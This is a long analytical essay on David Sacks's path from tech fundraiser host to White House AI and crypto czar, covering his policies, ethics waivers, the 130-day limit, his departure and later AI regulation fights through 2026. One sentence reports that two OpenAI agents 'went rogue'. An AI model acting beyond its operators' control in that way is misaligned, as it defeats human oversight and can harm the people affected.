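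Biden left the race on 21 July, and donors who had been holding back returned to support Harris. In *Off the sidelines*, Albergotti (2024) described wealthy Democrats in the industry competing to offer her their homes for fundraisers. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings said he was giving $7 million to a group supporting her. Leslie Feinzaig, who runs the venture firm Graham & Walker, started VCs for Kamala in late July, and hundreds of investors soon backed Harris (O'Brien, 2024).

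*The VCs for Kamala Zoom fundraiser* (Garfinkle, 2024) is a first-hand account of the group's online event on 7 August. As many as 600 people joined and gave about $150,000, including $50,000 from the veteran investor Ron Conway to match the first $50,000 donated. With earlier gifts, the group had raised about $176,000. The 80 to 100 guests at Sacks's house had reportedly raised 68 times that. Hastings's single gift was 40 times the group's total, so large donors mattered far more than large meetings on either side.

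### What kind of turn it was

Semafor argued that there was a real realignment beyond the famous endorsements, and that many mid-level executives who had grown rich on company shares had drifted away from the Democrats since 2020, citing unnamed people who knew those circles. The change is easier to see among the very richest. According to a summary by FlowingData (2025), the Washington Post examined political giving by the 100 wealthiest Americans and found big swings in recent years, with many technology billionaires turning to the Republicans in 2024.

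The Hoover Institution (2024), a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, called the dinner "a political marriage of convenience". Trump needed money, and the investors wanted different policies. The institution compared the episode to September 1992, when Republican technology executives led by John Sculley, then head of Apple, endorsed Bill Clinton because they liked his interest in computing. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also described Trump's new donors as "very transactional", and thought the shift was "wildly overstated".

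Newsom also argued, as did Brown, that these people had always been on the right and had only become louder, saying there had been "libertarian energy in the valley for decades". This is true of Thiel, who spoke at the Republican convention in 2016. But Andreessen, Sacks and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, all supported Hillary Clinton that year, as Mathews reported, and Palihapitiya gave heavily to Biden in 2020. Those four changed sides, though they may have disliked regulation for decades.

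The convenience explanation fits the venture capitalists best. Andreessen and Horowitz said they were choosing the candidate whose policies would help start-ups, and the policies they named affected their own funds. It fits Sacks less well, because he had argued about Ukraine and online censorship for years without any obvious profit. A broad realignment is the hardest explanation to support, since workers' donations and the county's votes show no sign of it. The executives Semafor reported on may have changed their minds without donating, and donation records would not show that.

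### The czar's job

Trump won the election on 5 November and announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December. His *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024) is a few sentences long, and half of it is about Sacks's career. It says that Sacks will "guide policy for the Administration" on AI and crypto and make America "the clear global leader in both areas". It gives him no separate task on AI and does not mention Biden's executive order, safety, computer chips or electricity.

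Sacks's separate task on crypto was to help draw up rules that would give the industry, in Trump's words, "the clarity it has been asking for". Trump's wording nearly repeated the industry's own complaint about the SEC. Only Congress could write such rules into law, so in practice the task meant drafting and lobbying. Sacks already had a bill in mind, which he had praised on the podcast in November. It had passed the House and would have moved many digital assets from the SEC to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller regulator that the industry preferred.

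Trump also asked Sacks to "safeguard Free Speech online" and steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". The request resembled Trump's promise in Iowa a year earlier to stop AI from censoring Americans. An adviser could probably do little beyond applying pressure, because private companies decide what to allow on their platforms, and the Supreme Court had indicated in July that the First Amendment protects many of those decisions.

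Finally, Sacks was to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside scientists and executives that writes reports for the president. It cannot issue regulations or spend research money.

The czar's post did not exist before Trump announced it. Axios' *Trump names Musk ally David Sacks "AI & crypto czar"* (2024) noted that it was still unclear how the post would fit into the government or what authority it would have. The appointment did not need Senate confirmation, because the Constitution requires that for senior officers who exercise the government's legal powers, and Sacks would only advise. He would have "no legal authority", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar Faces 'Tough Job' to Promote Industries* (2024), so he could not repeal a rule on AI or drop a lawsuit against a crypto company. The SEC's commissioners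 would decide whether to drop its lawsuits, and earlier that week Trump had chosen Paul Atkins, a supporter of crypto, to lead the commission.

Sacks was to be a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 to let the government borrow experts who had other jobs. Such an employee may serve up to 130 days in any twelve months, about half a normal working year, with or without pay. The number of days Sacks worked was later disputed. He could stay at Craft Ventures, and he did not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, although special employees normally file a confidential list. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) added that conflict-of-interest rules still applied, so he would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings.

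That rule is difficult for an investor whose job is to advise on his own industry. Sacks had stakes in Musk's companies and had launched Glue, an AI-based workplace messaging product, that year. Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) predicted that people would ask who benefited from each idea he proposed. It also doubted that he was a czar, since "czars get to issue orders".

### Whether the dinner led to the job

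Several journalists have connected the fundraiser with the appointment. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* that Trump's alliance with the industry "began with the support of podcasting venture capitalists", one of whom he later made czar. TIME said that Sacks had been "rewarded" with the post, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024). Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post said in Today, Explained's *What does Trump's AI czar want?* that the dinner "really cemented the deal". But Tiku had been asked how Trump and Sacks became involved with each other, so the "deal" was probably their alliance and not a job.

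Some evidence supports the connection. The dinner and the interview gave Sacks two long meetings with Trump in two weeks. Trump kept talking about the house and the clever people he had met there, so the evening clearly impressed him. Trump's statement announcing the appointment praises All-In as "the top podcast in Tech", though it does not mention the fundraiser or his own appearance on the show. Presidents of both parties have also given posts, usually ambassadorships, to people who raised money for them.

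Palihapitiya did most of the same things as Sacks. He co-hosted the dinner, sat on Trump's other side at the table and took part in the interview, yet Trump gave him no comparable office that December. He may not have wanted one. Still, if raising the money and hosting the interview had been enough, both men should have been in line for a reward, so something else about Sacks probably explains his appointment.

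One difference was Sacks's friendship with Vance. Sacks had given $1 million to a group supporting Vance's Senate campaign, and Vance had called him one of his "closest friends in the tech world", according to Blockworks' *Podcaster David Sacks cinches top crypto job in Trump Administration*. Vance had also introduced Sacks to Trump's son and helped bring about the dinner. By December, Vance was vice president-elect and well placed to recommend him.

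Musk, an old PayPal colleague, was another powerful friend of Sacks, whose firm had invested in SpaceX. Before Trump made his choice, GZERO Media's *Trump wants a White House AI czar* reported that Musk would not take the job himself but would have a say in who got it. This is the only reporting from before the announcement that identifies someone with influence over the selection. Musk's support is therefore at least as good an explanation for the appointment as the fundraiser, though the article does not show that Musk proposed Sacks.

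Crypto money explains why Trump created the job better than why he chose Sacks for it. The industry spent at least $238 million on the 2024 elections, according to Fox Business' *Crypto industry election spending tallies at least $238M, surpassing traditional giants*. That spending gave Trump a good reason to put someone friendly to the industry in charge of crypto policy. But Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, was known mainly for investing in business software and had made only a few crypto investments. If crypto donors had been choosing their own representative, they would have had many candidates with closer ties to the industry.

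The convention speech also set Sacks apart from Palihapitiya, since it made him one of Trump's most visible supporters in technology. Its effect is hard to separate from the fundraiser's, because the campaign may have invited him to speak partly because he hosted it. Vance's help is also hard to separate from the fundraiser, since he promoted both the event and Sacks. The fundraiser might have mattered mostly because it helped Sacks, who was already Vance's friend, become friends with Trump.

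In his statement, Trump cited Sacks's "knowledge, business experience, intelligence, and pragmatism" as the reasons for the choice, but did not mention who had suggested him. The reports on the appointment quote nobody from the transition describing how the decision was made. Shortly before the appointment, Sacks had talked on the podcast about the possibility of joining the administration. He said that a full-time post was unlikely because of a "key man" clause in his firm's agreements, a standard term that lets a fund's investors halt new investments if a named partner leaves, but that he might consider an advisory role. Trump then offered him a new, part-time advisory role that let him keep his firm, which suggests that somebody had either heard these comments or already worked out the terms with him.

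## Sacks in office and after, 2025 to 2026

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He had promised this in Iowa, months before Sacks supported him, so he would probably have done it without the dinner or the interview. Sacks was more involved in replacing it. On 23 January Trump gave Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write a plan for keeping America ahead in AI.

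### Rules for AI

According to Goldman, Sacks produced the AI Action Plan with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz. The 28-page plan contained more than 90 recommendations. Sacks and Krishnan wanted to loosen federal and state rules that they thought held AI back, build more data centres and power supply, and sell American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access to it. They also wanted the government to use only language models free of ideological bias.

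The administration launched the plan on 23 July 2025 at a live podcast in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". All-In hosted it with Hill and Valley, a group of legislators and technology investors whose founders included Jacob Helberg, a guest at the San Francisco dinner. Sacks presented his own government work on stage with his co-hosts, and the guests included Vance, Kratsios and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Goldman also reports Sacks saying that he never expected to go into government until Trump came on the podcast. This is direct testimony that the interview changed his plans, but Sacks had a podcast to promote, and his remark does not explain why Trump wanted him.

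Sacks found it much harder to override state AI laws, because only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, not an executive order. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from Trump's budget bill. Sacks also failed the first few times he pressed the White House to act alone, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws. By then states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of them about deepfakes or disclosing how models work.

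Sacks argued in an interview that "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hardest on start-ups, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). The argument has some merit for a small company that sells in every state, but it does not fit the best-known laws on the most powerful models, since California and New York put their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Some of Trump's own supporters distrusted the order because OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all lobbied for it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks's policies and complained that a nail salon faced ten times more regulation than AI.

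The order by itself left the state laws in force. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law, but Congress had not enacted one by December. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three leading federal bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Electricity

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power on 23 May 2025. He set a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. At $10,000 a kilowatt, the American price a host had quoted in the interview, the extra 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion. They would generate about 2,400 terawatt-hours a year, a little over half the electricity Americans used in 2025, so meeting the goal would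 still fall well short of the doubling that Trump thought AI needed.

Builders would also have to finish about twelve large reactors a year for 25 years, and they had finished three in the previous ten years. Quicker licensing will be of limited help, since the owners of Plant Vogtle incurred most of their extra costs after they had their licence.

The order on data-centre permits came on the day of the All-In event. It speeds up federal reviews for projects that need more than 100 megawatts and opens federal land to them. The eligible power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants but not wind or solar, which fits what Trump had said on the podcast. The order shows Sacks's part in energy policy most clearly, because infrastructure was one of the three pillars of his plan.

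But developers get many of their permits from state and local governments, which the order does not bind. In November 2026, voters went against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

### Chips for China

The hosts did not ask Trump about export controls in the interview, but Sacks often argued about them once in office. He said that if American companies could not sell AI chips abroad, Huawei would sell its own, and other countries would build their AI on Chinese technology. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden administration rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most of the world.

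Policy on chip sales to China swung back and forth. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy Biden's limits. It allowed sales again in July, about a week before the Action Plan recommended limiting China's access to American technology, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 in return for 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring officials to consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

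Sacks "presided over a loosening" of the Biden-era limits, Bose wrote for Reuters. The wording is suitably careful about Sacks's role, since Huang was also lobbying Trump in person. The New York Times went further in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, an investigation of Sacks published on 30 November 2025. It estimated that his policies had opened up as much as $200 billion in new sales for Nvidia and other giants, and reported that some of his advice went against national security recommendations and alarmed colleagues.

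The security objection is that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so each chip helps them catch up. Sacks's case depends on Chinese buyers staying with Nvidia, but they may want its chips only until Huawei's are good enough.

### Skilled workers

On 19 September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on employers for each new H-1B worker they bring from abroad. It was to lapse after twelve months unless extended, and a federal judge upheld it that December. For an engineer earning $150,000, the payment equals two-thirds of the first year's salary. Large companies can afford it more easily than start-ups, whose interests Andreessen and Horowitz had cited when they endorsed Trump.

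The fee does not directly contradict the green card pledge, because the immigration service said in October that employers would not have to pay it for someone already in the country who was switching to an H-1B from another visa. That exempts many foreign graduates of American colleges, the people Trump had talked about on the podcast. But they still don't get a green card with their diploma. On the day he announced the fee, Trump created a "gold card", which offers permanent residence to people who give the government $1 million.

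Sacks's known part in this is small. In December 2024 he defended Krishnan against Trump supporters angry that Krishnan wanted to lift the limits on each country's share of green cards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the H-1B fee with Trump.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Breaking the conflict-of-interest rules is a crime, but the White House can waive them. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to the memo The Lever quoted. The waiver allowed Sacks to help write rules for the whole industry but did not cover decisions about a particular company.

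By then, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025) in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. A waiver for AI followed in June. Sacks sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public.

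In a May 2025 letter to the government's ethics office, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that outsiders could not check the crypto waiver's facts because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance.

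The New York Times counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit". Sacks denied it (Fortune, 2025). He wrote on X that five reporters had spent months on accusations he had "debunked in detail" (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*), and he hired a defamation law firm to write to the paper. On All-In, he said that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, that the job had "cost me a lot of money", and that the ethics office had approved his waivers. The Times stood by its reporting.

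The figure of 449 may sound worse than it is, because it counts companies, not dollars, and by 2025 a great many software firms claimed some tie to AI. Sacks may well have lost money by selling when he did, since AI companies went on rising in value, but his reply does not address his critics' objection to the stakes he had kept. Proving a personal gain would require knowing what those stakes were worth before and after a decision he influenced.

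### The 130 days

On 17 September 2025, Warren, four other senators and three members of the House asked Sacks how many days he had worked of the 130 he was allowed each year. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), there had been 167 working days between the inauguration and the letter, and he would have passed the limit in late July if he had worked every weekday. They gave him until 1 October to supply a list of the days he had worked.

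Craft said Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as czar. Under the ethics office's guidance, any day with more than trivial government work counts toward the limit, so the legislators asked whether he had held meetings or answered official emails from California. The count also affected his income, because the looser rules for temporary staff let Craft keep paying him.

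To stay within the limit over a full year, Sacks could work an average of no more than two and a half days a week. That is plausible for an ordinary adviser, but less plausible for someone who wrote the Action Plan, argued about chip exports and lobbied for the order on state laws. Without a list of the days he worked, however, outsiders cannot say that he broke the rule.

### Why he left

Sacks told Bloomberg Television on 26 March 2026 that he was no longer czar because he had "used up that time", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). An official confirmed this to The Daily Signal, which added that Sacks had not served his 130 days consecutively.

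If the White House had started a new count on the anniversary of the inauguration, only 66 days had passed by then, too few to reach the 130-day limit. The explanation works if his formal appointment began later than the inauguration, or if the White House kept a rolling count. But under a rolling count his oldest days would have dropped out each week and he could have continued at a slower pace, so the limit explains a pause more easily than a permanent departure.

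Sacks's campaign against state laws had made him enemies among Trump's supporters, and he could have become a liability in an election year. But Trump had sided with him in December, and six days before Sacks left, the White House had published the national framework he wanted. Sacks said he would continue to promote it. Earlier in March he had called for the United States to "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, which Bose described as a rare public call from a prominent figure in the administration. Even if Trump resented this, he did not cut Sacks off.

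Sacks moved to PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, which he co-chairs with Kratsios. Trump had already asked him to lead the council in December 2024. The day before Sacks announced his exit, the White House said the council's members would include Andreessen, Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The day limit is still the best-supported reason for his departure because both he and an official gave it, although both would have preferred a technical reason to an embarrassing one.

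### Influence without the post

That spring Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software, alarmed White House officials enough that they considered reviewing new models for 90 days before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could let China pull ahead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also attributed the change to the industry, and noted that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulation.

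The order Trump signed in June lets companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. These events suggest that Sacks still had influence without the post, but he and the executives were making the same argument, so it is hard to say whose call mattered.

He did not get light-touch regulation in practice, either. Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

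By summer, some developers were asking for rules. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed legislation to slow AI development after two of the company's agents went rogue, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

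On the podcast that August, Sacks called the proposed safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and most of them must join. Sacks expected voluntary AI standards to become compulsory in the same way and to disadvantage open models, which anyone can download.

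On 12 September Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, and asked for an exemption from antitrust law so they could discuss how. Sacks replied on X that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the leading companies "to agree not to build it". He wrote that they should stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Two days later he told Bloomberg that he agreed with Lina Khan, the former antitrust official whom investors had resented in 2024 for challenging mergers. She had written that AI companies should face lawsuits, and possibly prosecution, if they released unsafe products.

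He would also accept some standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He told CBS he thought the wider alarm was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks was right to be suspicious of rivals who want permission to limit what they make, and of any approval scheme that would replace their liability for harm. But he was telling competitors to agree among themselves while refusing them the legal protection they would need to do so. A company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its own worth.

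On 14 September, Trump rang Huang while Huang was being interviewed at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put the call on speaker. Trump said of the warnings about AI, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He also called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years", suggested that China might be behind the resistance to it, and criticised states that refused permits for data centres (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). Huang was milder, praising the courage of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety and saying that companies should pause if they felt out of control.

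### The other hosts and the new task force

By then Friedberg also sat on PCAST. Palihapitiya remained a prominent supporter of Trump, while Calacanis often criticised the president over Iran and inflation, according to Basu. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, told Basu that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, and said he would soon name a new czar. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) lists Palihapitiya among the candidates. People close to Sacks told Curi he was unlikely to return. Curi expected private investments to be a problem for many candidates from the industry, and thought Trump might turn to insiders.

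On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton had chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, when it sued the crypto company Ripple, whose chief lawyer later came to Sacks's dinner. Scott Kupor, Andreessen Horowitz's first employee and now head of the government's personnel office, joined the task force, along with the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the podcast's hosts was on that list. The week before, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which was close to the first step Sacks had warned about in August.

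Sacks had also given his blessing to a campaign operation of more than $100 million to help candidates who backed Trump's AI agenda in the November midterms. Republicans lost both houses of Congress. "We lost all the podcast bros," Sacks said on All-In that weekend. He blamed the defeat on a "perception" that life had become unaffordable, and said the economy was in fact "quite good". Koebler (2026) reviewed the episode with open contempt in *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when Warren, who could not make Sacks answer her questions about his 130 days, will be part of a majority whose committees can issue subpoenas.
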